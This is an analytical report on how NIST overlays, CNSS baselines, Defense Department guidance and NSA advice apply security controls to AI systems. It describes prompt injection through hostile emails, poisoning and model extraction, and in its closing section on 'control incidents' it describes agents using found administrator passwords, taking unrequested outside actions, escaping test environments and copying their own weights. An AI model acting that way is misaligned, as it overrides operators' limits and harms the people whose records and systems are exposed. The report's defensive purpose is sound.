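The opposing view is that learned behavior needs its own controls. Even Kressel and colleagues argue that existing frameworks do not fully address AI risks, and that assessors who use criteria for ordinary systems may miss threats. In their question for AC-3, for example, an assessor asks how the agency approves access to a chat function in order to reduce direct prompt injection, and the sample answer has a blank for the method. Filling in the blank shows that the agency has a method, but not that the method works.

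Some organizations have already written separate controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and the alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) explain how organizations that use AI can apply them. NIST has left the question open, and its January outline invited proposals for controls and enhancements that are not in SP 800-53.

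The case for interpreting existing controls to cover models is strong where a suitable control exists. RA-5 and CM-2 can apply if agencies and assessors agree that they should. The case is weaker for behavior on hostile inputs, because no control requires models to resist them, so an assessor cannot fail a system that doesn't. A new control could require owners to measure their models' resistance and report the results to the authorizing official, though it would not make the models resistant.

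An agency can do this before NIST decides. NIST already allows agencies to take a compensating control from another source if the catalogue has no suitable one. Similarly, the benefits agency could add its own requirement to the security plan, such as sending the assistant a set of hostile test emails after every model update and counting how often it discloses a record.

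## What is NIST adding with its AI control overlays?

NIST is responding to these gaps with a set of overlays for AI systems. Each will select the SP 800-53 controls that matter most for one kind of AI and explain how to apply them. The overlays are voluntary, and organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. So far NIST has published only 11 worked entries, all for predictive AI. These would add six controls that a moderate-impact system might otherwise lack. The rest is mostly advice on controls the system should already have.

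### From a workshop request to five use cases

The overlays grew out of another NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile, a guide for people who run security programs. Participants in the profile's workshops told NIST they also wanted guidance on implementing particular controls, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology.

On August 14, 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper with five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. In its January 2026 outline, NIST planned five Interagency Reports (IRs) for these use cases. One would explain the method, and the other four would contain the overlays, with single agents and groups of agents covered in the same volume. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists resume review and credit underwriting among its examples of predictive AI.

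| Planned report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using agents, singly or in groups |

The document assistant would fall under several of these overlays. Its language model is generative, its ability to send replies makes it an agent, and the filter that screens its mail is predictive. NIST expects organizations to combine overlays in such cases, so the benefits agency might have to reconcile three sets of advice on AC-6.

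The generative overlay may also fit the assistant only loosely. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes a use case in which employees use a language model for internal work such as writing summaries, and the model draws on local files, the web or both. The sources listed do not include mail from strangers, which is the assistant's most dangerous input.

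### A slipping schedule

NIST has repeatedly missed its target dates for a first draft. In 2025 Martin Stanley, a NIST researcher, expected an overlay within six months to a year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands*. After the concept paper, NIST aimed for a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025. On January 8, 2026, it instead released the annotated outline for a workshop the following week.

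The outline set a new target of the third fiscal quarter, which ended on June 30, for the overview and the predictive overlay. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that in May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's Security Engineering and Risk Management Group, expected the predictive draft in the summer and the agent draft in late summer or early fall. The outline had put agents last in the series, so NIST had apparently moved them up.

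On December 2, 2026, NIST's project page listed neither draft. Its latest news was the project's October 20 renaming from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS, and its newest document was still the January outline. The first drafts were five months behind the outline's schedule, and NIST gave no reason on the page. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. That looks optimistic, because all five volumes still have to go through public comment.

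### How NIST builds an overlay

Under the method in the outline, NIST first maps the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy to controls that could prevent or limit them. It then identifies which of those controls are in the moderate baseline and assumes the organization has implemented them. Finally, it tailors the controls to a use case by suggesting parameter values, changing the wording of requirements or adding to the discussion.

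For example, the outline links data poisoning (NISTAML.013) to two controls, AC-6 and SA-11(2). AC-6 is in the moderate baseline, so NIST assumes the organization already has it and adds only guidance on applying it to models and training pipelines. SA-11(2), which covers threat modeling, is outside the baseline, so an agency that follows the overlay would have to add it.

NIST keeps the overlays short by assuming that the moderate baseline is already in place, but it may not be. An agency may have implemented a control for its ordinary software and never applied it to the model. Or the system may be low-impact and have a smaller baseline. An overlay may include an enhancement without its parent control because NIST assumes the agency has already implemented the parent. But SA-11, the parent of SA-11(2), is not in the low baseline. The owner of a low-impact system could therefore ask a developer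 for threat modeling without asking for the basic security testing that SA-11 requires. NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives and says it will revisit the assumption.

An earlier version of the method dealt better with controls that agencies apply too narrowly. In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev proposed four steps: choose a use case, assess its risks, select and tailor controls, and compare the result with the controls already in place. The comparison was meant to show where existing controls address AI risks and where they do not. They also noted that organizations do not apply every control to every component. The January method omits the comparison, so each agency has to remember to make it.

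The mapping step also leaves a lot to judgment. In an illustration, Pillitteri and Vassilev named 11 controls that might help against model poisoning and left the list open. MITRE's mapping lists only one control, SR-3, for the same attack. Ten of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, so the longer list would add few new requirements.

### Two uses of predictive AI

The outline applies the method to two business processes, each with a model that runs on the organization's own computers or on a vendor's. In the first, the model analyzes sensor data from equipment, predicts failures and automatically creates maintenance work orders. In the second, the model scans resumes, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the initial screening.

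The two cases differ mainly in who supplies the data. The maintenance model uses the organization's own data, so an outsider would usually have to compromise a sensor or a network to feed it false readings. The hiring model takes input from the public, so any applicant can try wording that might raise their score. The benefits agency's mail filter also takes input from outsiders, because strangers write all the mail it processes.

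In both cases, the organization also updates the model from results. The maintenance model learns from the repairs that equipment needed, and the hiring model learns from successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. An applicant who tricks the hiring model into recommending an interview may therefore also influence its next version. One misleading resume would probably have little effect, but a coordinated group of applicants could have a larger one.

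### The sample entries

NIST divides a model's life into training, deployment and maintenance. Each sample entry lists the stages at which the control applies, NIST's assumptions, the tailoring and the IDs of relevant attacks. The table summarizes all 11 entries. Targeted poisoning, which appears twice, means tampering with training data to cause errors on a few chosen inputs.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | When it applies | Attacks that NIST links to it |
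|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 (least privilege) | Yes | Continuously | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-2 (baseline configuration) | Yes | Training, maintenance | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-4 (impact analyses) | Yes | Continuously | Evasion |
| RA-5 (vulnerability scanning) | Yes | Continuously | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| SI-4(2) (automated monitoring) | Yes | Continuously | Model extraction |
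| SA-11(2) (threat modeling) | No | Training, deployment | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks |
| SA-15(1) (quality metrics) | No | Training, deployment | Evasion |
| SA-15(8) (reuse of threat information) | No | All three stages | Evasion |
| SC-5(3) (detecting denial of service) | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction |
| SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration) | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction, attacks that reveal training data |
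| SI-3(8) (detecting unauthorized commands) | No | Continuously | Model poisoning |

The links to attacks look provisional. NIST's discussion of SI-4(2) mentions poisoning and evasion, but the entry's only attack ID is the one for model extraction. SC-5(3) protects availability, yet it also has the ID for model extraction instead of the one for energy-latency attacks. No entry has the ID for backdoor poisoning. NIST describes the list as incomplete and names 48 more candidate controls, ranging from output filtering (SI-15) to automatic voltage controls for power equipment (PE-9(2)). It may also have to redo the links if the taxonomy's successor, which NIST released in draft in November, changes the IDs. For now, an agency shouldn't rely on the links to judge which attacks it has covered.

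NIST explains that **least privilege (AC-6)** covers services, models and data pipelines as well as people. It suggests that organizations consider separate identities for the training pipeline, the live model and the monitoring software, and limit service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. At the benefits agency, the process that retrains the mail filter could have permission to replace the model, while the live filter could only read it. An intruder who took over the live filter could then misdirect mail but could not alter the stored model.

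NIST also expects permissions to change over the model's life, so an agency that reviewed them only at launch could miss later changes. None of this goes beyond AC-6's existing text, so the entry will mainly help people who would not have thought to apply the control to a training pipeline.

**RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning,** is the only entry with a parameter value, which tells organizations when to scan. Part of that value still requires each organization to set its own intervals based on risk. RA-5 also has a blank for how quickly to fix vulnerabilities, which NIST does not fill in. The usual deadline for a software patch may be unrealistic if the fix involves retraining a model.

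NIST links this control to model poisoning, but a scan is more likely to find a flaw that lets an intruder reach the model than to detect the tampering itself.

**SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration.** NIST extends this control beyond files and network traffic, where security teams usually look for exfiltration, to information that escapes through normal use of the model, including details of its algorithms and training data. It suggests testing whether an attacker could introduce data that helps extract more of the training set. Test frequency may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. NIST also says additional protections are necessary but does not name any.

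NIST's suggestion in this entry that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training is questionable, because a thief who copies the fine-tuning files before launch gets the same personal details as one who copies them afterward. NIST also suggests that ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent exfiltration at that stage, and they may indeed work better then.

### What an assessor could test

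NIST leaves the wording of all 11 requirements unchanged, but selecting the six controls outside the baseline still adds to what an agency must do. For example, an agency that adopts SC-7(10) as written must prevent exfiltration and test its defenses, and the assessor can ask to see the results. The agency might never have added this control without the overlay.

For the five controls already in the baseline, the overlay changes much less. Suppose an assessor finds that the mail filter's training pipeline and live service share an account. The assessor could fail the agency on AC-6 if the account has more access than either task needs, but not just because the agency ignored NIST's advice on separate identities. Another assessor might not mention the shared account.

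RA-5 is easier to check. If the agency adopts NIST's value and retrains the filter on March 3, the assessor can look for a scan after that date. They could still disagree, because NIST recommends a scan after "significant" changes but does not define the term or say how soon the scan must follow. The agency could avoid the dispute by writing in its security plan that any retraining counts as significant and that the scan must take place before the new version goes live.

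Pillitteri and Vassilev wrote in 2025 that AI security needs guidelines that assessors can apply consistently. They saw an advantage in building on SP 800-53, because agencies could reuse the assessment procedures in SP 800-53A. But those procedures do not test advice that appears only in a control's discussion section.

NIST could still put some of the advice into the requirements, since its template allows changes to their wording. Two assessors would then be more likely to reach the same finding. But specific wording can be hard to apply to different arrangements. For example, an agency that rents a model may have no say in which accounts the vendor uses to train it. NIST may reasonably prefer guidance until it has seen how agencies use the overlays, but agencies cannot rely on that guidance to produce consistent assessments.

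### The Cyber AI Profile and the developer documents

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596) deals with planning a security program and does not prescribe controls for individual systems. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which sets out the outcomes a security program should achieve, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. NIST released a preliminary draft of the profile on December 16, 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

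The draft has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first overlaps with the overlays. A law firm's summary, Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the example of power grids that use AI to balance loads.

An agency could use both documents. The benefits agency's head of security might use the profile to decide which AI risks to address first, and the document assistant's owner could then use an overlay to choose controls. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, notes that NIST has long paired broad frameworks with technical catalogues in this way.

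The profile is also late. Pillitteri expected it in the summer of 2026, subject to agency approval. In mid-November, NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The overlay for developers would draw on two other NIST documents. SP 800-218A adapts NIST's secure software development practices to generative AI and to powerful general-purpose models that people could also use to cause harm. According to NIST, it identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them. AI 800-1, still a draft, is from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and covers how developers can anticipate, measure and reduce misuse of such models. CAISI released the first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after feedback from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026).

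NIST would map SP 800-53 controls to SP 800-218A and AI 800-1, if it has the resources. The benefits agency licenses its model from a vendor and cannot inspect the original training, but with this mapping it could ask the vendor for evidence on each control in terms its assessor already uses. SP 800-218A would probably be more useful to the agency than AI 800-1, which is mainly about the harm people could do with a model and has less guidance on protecting the systems that run it.

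### Comments from outside NIST

Many in the security industry share NIST's premise that AI does not require a new approach. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, agreed in its comments on the profile's concept paper that AI brings new challenges but did not think they necessarily call for fundamental changes. Others in the field also told NIST not to duplicate existing work, and security chiefs short of time asked for help setting priorities.

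Reviewers of the profile's preliminary draft raised more specific objections. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* counts more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, over half of them on technical details. Reviewers repeatedly asked for an explanation of the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". They also raised the particular risks of agents and issues in the AI supply chain, including AI bills of materials, which list an AI system's components. Some wanted a more flexible format, such as sortable tables.

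The objection about standard practices also applies to the overlays, although it was not about them. NIST assumes that the moderate baseline is in place, which implies that standard practice applies to every baseline control an overlay omits. But a system owner can't tell whether NIST omitted a control because it judged the ordinary version sufficient for a model or because it has not yet considered it. NIST could resolve this by publishing a short list of the controls it considered and left out, with reasons.

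NIST will take longer to meet the request for more on agents. It chose predictive AI for its first overlay, so the published entries contain little about a system that reads mail and acts on it. According to Washington Technology, Pillitteri said at a conference in May that NIST would issue the drafts one at a time so that it could apply the lessons of each to the next and still publish quickly. He said speed mattered because organizations are already adopting AI. The plan is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it depends on getting the first draft out. Until then, the benefits agency must work out for itself how AC-6 should limit an assistant that can send email.

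## How are AI controls chosen for defense and national security systems?

Defense programs depend less on NIST's unfinished overlays than civilian agencies do, because they start from stricter baselines and the Defense Department has had its own guide to choosing controls for AI since July 2024. The baselines are probably more useful than the guide. They require several safeguards that NIST's moderate baseline omits, while the guide lists hundreds of controls without explaining which attacks each one addresses.

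### Three ratings instead of one

The control baselines for national security systems come from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body with its secretariat at the National Security Agency. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (Instruction 1253, 2022) covers how agencies rate these systems and select their controls. It takes precedence over NIST's publications where they differ.

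The Defense Department also uses the instruction for systems unrelated to national security, such as payroll. Its framework requires the heads of its services and agencies to categorize every system under the instruction, and a 2023 memorandum confirms that the rule covers all systems.

CNSS does not use NIST's "high water mark" rule and keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. Its tables show which of the three each control protects and at what level an agency needs it. The security baseline is then everything that at least one rating calls for:

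baseline = C(confidentiality rating) ∪ I(integrity rating) ∪ A(availability rating)

CNSS argues that this fits the controls more closely to the system, so owners have less tailoring to do afterward. Owners cannot lower a rating just to avoid controls. They must keep the rating and justify the removal of each control separately.

### A system with high integrity and low availability

Suppose a Defense Department office uses a model to label buildings in commercial satellite photos. Planners use the labels to compile a list of sites, such as hospitals, that forces must not strike. A wrong label could lead to deaths, so the integrity impact is high. The office updates the list once a month and could manage without the model for a few days, so the availability impact is low.

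The owner rates each type of information and takes the highest rating in each column.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photos | Low | High | Low |
| Labels and site list | Moderate | High | Low |
| Staff accounts and logs | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | Low |

NIST's rule would make this a high-impact system in every respect. Under CNSS's rule, the office doesn't need an alternate storage site (CP-6), an alternate processing site (CP-7) or backup telecommunications (CP-8), because these controls apply only at moderate or high availability. The high integrity rating still requires penetration testing (CA-8) and a check that vendors' code is authentic before anyone installs it (SI-7(15)). The office can therefore spend its money on keeping the labels correct.

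Separate ratings can also leave out a control that would help against another kind of attack. Someone copying a model, which is called model extraction, may send the same bursts of queries as someone trying to overload it. NIST's outline links SC-5(3), which detects denial of service, to model extraction. CNSS treats SC-5(3) only as an availability control, so the labeling system would not get it, but the system would still get SI-4(2), automated monitoring, which might catch the same bursts.

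### What the stricter baselines add

Unlike NIST, CNSS assumes that insider threats exist and that skilled attackers are targeting national security systems and may already be inside them. It therefore adds controls, though it describes them as minimal protection. For example, AC-6 (least privilege) applies even at the lowest confidentiality or integrity rating, and SR-4 (provenance), which is in no NIST baseline, applies to every national security system.

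The stricter baselines include some of the six controls in NIST's outline that a moderate-impact civilian system would lack. The last column covers the Defense Department's guide.

| Control | When CNSS requires it | Does the labeling system get it? | Is it in the guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-11(2) (threat modeling) | Any rating is high | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration) | Always | Yes | No |
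| SC-5(3) (detecting denial of service) | Availability is moderate or high | No | Yes |
| SA-15(1) (quality metrics) | Never | No | No |
| SA-15(8) (reuse of threat information) | Never | No | No |
| SI-3(8) (detecting unauthorized commands) | Never | No | No |

If a military pay office ran the document assistant with the same ratings as the benefits agency, its baseline would also include SC-7(10), SR-4 and output filtering (SI-15). The office still would not have to have an employee review outgoing replies, because AC-4(9), the control for that review, isn't in any of the CNSS baselines either.

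CNSS also sets many of the control values that NIST leaves to each agency. For instance, agencies must scan for vulnerabilities (RA-5) at least every 30 days. The value for input validation (SI-10) suits AI less well. It covers all inputs to web, application and database servers, plus any other input that could carry an exploit meant to run code or overflow memory. Camera input fed directly to a model might not be covered, since a sticker on a truck can mislead the model without running any code.

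The rules for removing controls are stricter too. An agency may drop a control if the system does not face the risk it addresses, but not because the agency lacks money or staff. If a vendor refuses to disclose where its training data came from, the program can't just delete SR-4. It has to find a compensating control or record the gap and its risks in the POA&M.

### Overlays for special cases

The baselines do not cover classified information or connections between networks with different security levels, which CNSS calls cross-domain connections. Separate overlays cover both, and others cover spacecraft, intelligence and privacy. If the office moved its labels from an unclassified network to a classified one, it would probably need the classified and cross-domain overlays. If overlays conflict, the authorizing official and the agency's senior privacy official work with the system's owner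 to resolve the conflict.

Civilian agencies also use these overlays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* includes the overlay for classified systems.

The 2022 instruction lists no overlay for AI, and the Defense Department's 2025 guide lists none from CNSS in its references. CNSS publishes overlays separately from the instruction and keeps some on a restricted website, so an AI overlay could exist without appearing in public documents.

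### The Defense Department's AI guide

The Defense Department's advice on AI is in its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The guide probably grew out of an earlier overlay that David McKeown, the department's chief information security officer, described to Federal News Network. He said his team had written the overlay to protect training data, inputs, outputs and models. Other overlays give detailed instructions, but he called this one "a little bit more vague" and said it was a start. The guide covers the same topics in similarly general terms, although neither it nor the interview mentions a connection.

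The department issued version 1 of the guide on July 2, 2024, and version 2 on July 14, 2025. The main addition in version 2 was controls for assessing models separately from the systems that host them. On July 19, 2026, the U.S. Department of War's *Library* still listed the guide without a version number (Department of War has been an additional name for the Defense Department since September 2025). The guide was not among the library's new items, but a program should still check the date on the cover before relying on version 2.

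The guide applies to every AI system that the department or its contractors operate. It isn't retroactive, though the department wants programs to use it when they upgrade a system and in their annual control reviews. It sets no standards for how well a model should perform.

The department recommends starting categorization early and identifying every type of information the system will handle. It considers confidentiality and integrity the main concerns for most AI systems, but notes that availability matters when troops need information quickly. The exact ratings depend on the mission.

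The guide recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every reauthorization, in case the rating needs to change. In the labeling system, for example, anyone can buy the individual photos, but a finished list of several hundred sites could reveal which region the planners are studying. The guide tells programs to consider this risk of aggregation, and the owner might have to raise the confidentiality rating even though the photos had not changed.

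The guide covers a system from purchase to disposal. For each of the first four phases, it has one table of threats and one of controls.

| Phase | Threats listed | Controls and enhancements listed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 1 (a compromised supply chain) | 15 |
| Development | 4, including poisoning and unauthorized access | About 200 |
| Deployment and use | 23 | About 120 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 |
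| Decommissioning | None | None |

The guide's short passage on decommissioning says programs should account for a model's data and also its weights, test results and containers (packaged copies of software), which an ordinary disposal plan could miss. A discarded copy of the weights could give an attacker the whole model.

### Do the tables help a program choose?

Each control table has one column for the infrastructure layer (the servers, storage and networks that host the model) and another for the AI model. Marks show whether a control applies to one or both. The separate columns encourage programs to check whether a control that protects the server also protects the model, a check that agencies tend to miss with RA-5 and CM-2.

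The marks can be hard to interpret. In the deployment table, multifactor login for administrators (IA-2(1)) is marked for the model but not the infrastructure, even though people log in to servers. Most enhancements in that table are marked only for the model, perhaps because the infrastructure has to meet the full CNSS baseline anyway. But some are marked for both, and a few only for the infrastructure. Emergency shutoff (PE-10), which NIST wrote for cutting electrical power, is marked for both. The department may want programs to be able to switch off a model quickly, but the guide does not explain the entry.

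The threat tables are a bigger problem. The 23 deployment threats, which come from MITRE ATLAS and other sources, include model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, and cost harvesting, in which an attacker sends requests to run up the owner's computing bill. But the list mixes different kinds of items. "Misconfiguration" is a weakness, "full model access" is a level of access, and "verify attack" is a step in which attackers check that their method works. The list has an entry for "injection attacks" but no separate one for prompt injection.

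The guide addresses all 23 attacks in a single paragraph, which calls for suitable configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. This is reasonable advice for any computer system, but different attacks need different defenses. Limiting the detail in a model's answers might hinder model inversion, while capping each user's requests would help more against cost harvesting. Encrypting stored data would stop neither, since the attacker queries the running model.

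A program team worried about model inversion therefore has to search about 120 controls for the relevant ones. The development table is even longer, partly because it includes SA-8 and all 33 of its enhancements. These are general engineering principles such as "reduced complexity", and they make up about a sixth of the table.

Some useful controls appear in only one phase:

- **SR-4 (provenance)** is in the acquisition table, marked for models, but not in the development table. A team that buys a model and later collects its own data for fine-tuning could overlook the origin of that data.
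- **SI-7 (integrity checks)** is in the development table and missing from the deployment table. Yet an intruder can replace a model's weights after it enters service, and one of the 23 deployment threats is "erode model integrity".
- **SI-10 (input validation)** does appear in the deployment table, for both the infrastructure and the model. It is absent from the development table, where it could help to reject malformed training records.
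- **CM-4 (impact analyses)** is in the development table only, although the guide acknowledges that models may keep changing in use.

The CNSS baselines make up for most of these omissions. SR-4 and RA-5 apply at every rating, SI-10 and CM-4 apply at every integrity rating, and SI-7 applies when integrity is moderate or high. The labeling system would therefore need all five controls throughout its life. The main danger is that a busy team will treat the guide's deployment table as a complete list and stop checking the integrity of the weights once the system launches. The baselines do not require SI-7 for a system with a low integrity rating.

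SI-20, tainting, is a more original choice because it is in none of CNSS's baselines. An organization plants marked data in a system so it can later tell whether someone has taken information out. The guide lists it for models in both development and deployment. For example, the office could put a few invented buildings in its training data and look for them in other people's datasets. This could reveal a theft that monitoring had missed, though it would not prevent one. The guide gives no instructions for doing this with a model. Invented buildings could also cause wrong labels, so the office would have to keep them out of the site list.

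### How the guide compares with NIST's overlays

NIST's overlays are still incomplete, so the comparison uses the method and sample entries in its January 2026 outline.

| | Defense Department guide | NIST overlays |
|---|---|---|
| Source of threats | MITRE ATLAS, interviews with the department's experts and its own analysis | NIST's taxonomy of attacks |
| Starting baseline | CNSS baseline for the system's three ratings | NIST's moderate baseline |
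| Detail | Long lists for all kinds of AI, with marks but no explanation of each control | 11 entries for predictive AI, with discussion, timing and linked attacks |
| Force | Guidance; programs choose what is appropriate and feasible | Voluntary |

The guide's broader coverage, which includes language models and autonomous weapons, helps a program that can't wait. NIST's entries are more useful once a program has picked a control. For AC-6 (least privilege), the guide gives only the control's name and two marks, while NIST suggests separate identities for the training pipeline and the live model.

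A defense program can combine the NIST and CNSS controls without much difficulty. Five of NIST's 11 entries concern controls that NIST assumes a system already has. CNSS requires four of them (AC-6, CM-2, CM-4 and RA-5) even for a system whose three ratings are all low, and it requires the fifth, SI-4(2), once any rating reaches moderate.

Neither document requires a program to do anything about AI. Because the Defense Department published the AI tables as guidance, a program can skip SI-20 without giving a reason. The department's framework requires programs to use the overlays on its internal risk management site, so if the department had published the tables there as an overlay, a program would probably have had to justify skipping the control.

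The wording about what is "feasible" could also mislead, because it applies to the guide's suggestions. CNSS does not let a program drop a baseline control for being too hard to implement. If a program uses the guide to shorten its list of controls, the authorizing official should compare the result with the CNSS baseline before approving the security plan.

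## What does the NSA's AI guidance add?

Defense programs can also use guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA), which is more practical than the Defense Department's tables. None of the NSA guidance described here binds an authorizing official. Its most original part covers AI agents that exceed their limits without an attacker's involvement, a danger outside NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

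### The center and its remit

General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, announced an AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. According to Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the center combined the agency's existing work on AI security, and its tasks included developing best practices and ways to evaluate risk. It covers national security systems and the defense industrial base, meaning the companies that supply the military. NSA now calls it the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which is also the title of the page describing its work.

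NSA defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Poisoning makes a model learn the wrong thing, evasion and prompt injection make it do the wrong thing, and extraction makes it reveal something secret. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, lists guidance against these attacks as the first function of NSA's AI Security Center. The center advises the agencies that own AI systems, but those agencies' authorizing officials still decide whether to authorize them.

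### Advice on deployment, data and agents

NSA gives most of this advice in short cybersecurity information sheets, usually with other agencies. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) advises organizations that run models developed elsewhere to obtain a threat model from the developer, check that nobody has altered the model files, restrict access to the weights and repeat their tests after each update. The sheet predates most current agents but is still a reasonable checklist for hosting a model. For the benefits agency, the request for a threat model may be the most useful part, since the moderate baseline does not require one.

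In May 2025, NSA and its partners issued *AI Data Security*, a sheet that covers unreliable data sources, deliberate poisoning and drift, which happens when live data gradually moves away from the data used in training. The agencies advised operators to record where data came from, sign it cryptographically, limit access to it and watch for drift. If the benefits agency had recorded which letters it used for fine-tuning, it could remove a suspicious batch and retrain the model. Drift can happen without an attacker. For example, a new type of benefit could change the letters enough to make the mail filter less accurate.

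NSA has also worked with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on an updated publication about software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. Like vulnerability scans, these lists can help an agency find an outdated library but not a backdoor in a model's weights.

The sheet most relevant to the document assistant is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NSA (2026) and Australia's cybersecurity agency released with other partners on April 30. The sheet covers five types of risk, according to ExecutiveGov: privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability. The partners advise organizations to deploy agents in stages and, TechInformed reports, to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

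The benefits agency could follow this advice by first letting the assistant draft answers from published leaflets, with an employee sending each one. It could later give the assistant access to case files, and finally permission to send mail. The authorizing official could make it a condition of the ATO that the owner get approval before each new stage. This would delay most of the savings, because the assistant is most useful when it can read the files.

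### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions. It followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and broke into real organizations.

The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. But NSA (2026) encourages all organizations that use AI to adopt them, and considers them particularly important for people who protect national security systems. The document assistant does short tasks with few tools, so its owner would probably need only some of them.

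The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. In "control incident", "control" means the operator's control over the agent, not a security control listed in SP 800-53. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

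An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies explain in a footnote that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed. Many of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy therefore don't meet the definition, even when they cause the same damage. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, though one event can be both.

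| Event at the benefits agency | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the assistant send out someone's record | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| The assistant cannot open a file, so it uses an administrator's password that it found in another document | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant finds the password and tries it, but the login fails | Probably a near-miss | Possibly |
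| Without instruction, the assistant writes to a newspaper to correct an article about benefit rates | Yes, if the action is significant | Possibly not |

An investigator may struggle to tell the first two kinds of event apart. If the agency keeps only the assistant's replies, it can see that a record was sent out but not whether a hidden instruction caused it. It would also need the emails and file passages that the assistant read. The cause affects the remedy, because blocking a sender helps only if a hostile message prompted the assistant to act. Narrow permissions would reduce the damage in both cases.

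NSA's announcement describes control incidents more loosely than the practices do, as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. That wording could include prompt injection, and it seems to exclude an incident that stays inside a test environment. An agency that wants to count incidents consistently should use the definition in the practices.

### The ten practices

The agencies arrange the practices in five stages. The examples in the last column show how the benefits agency might apply them.

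| Stage | Practices | Example for the document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Prepare staff and the organization to respond | Limit the assistant's network connections and rehearse a shutdown |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Raise an alert when a reply goes to someone who did not write in, and test the alert |
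| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down the activity | Save what the model read and suspend its mail account |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the failed test before the assistant sends mail again |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell the people whose records went out, then CISA, then the public |

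Much of the first practice is familiar security advice, such as least privilege and restricted network access. But the agencies also tell organizations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. NIST did not assume malicious insiders when it set its baselines, and a capable agent with a valid account can do much the same damage as a malicious insider. A civilian agency that accepts this advice therefore has good reason to add controls beyond its baseline.

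Organizations should also use single-use infrastructure where possible. If the software starts a fresh copy of the assistant for each case and deletes it afterward, the assistant cannot leave behind files that affect the next case. Another item covers hidden channels, especially any that an agent could use to copy its own weights or run a model without monitoring.

The agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about a task's scope and limits. This is the only one of the ten items under the first practice that does not cite existing security guidance, perhaps because ordinary software does not need its limits explained in prose. Instructions do not enforce anything, but they are useful, including for classification, since an investigator can more easily show that an agent broke a written rule than an implicit one.

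People and AI systems should both test the safeguards before an organization relies on them. The agencies would allow AI testers only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The benefits agency could meet this condition by testing a copy of the assistant with invented records and a mail server that delivers no messages.

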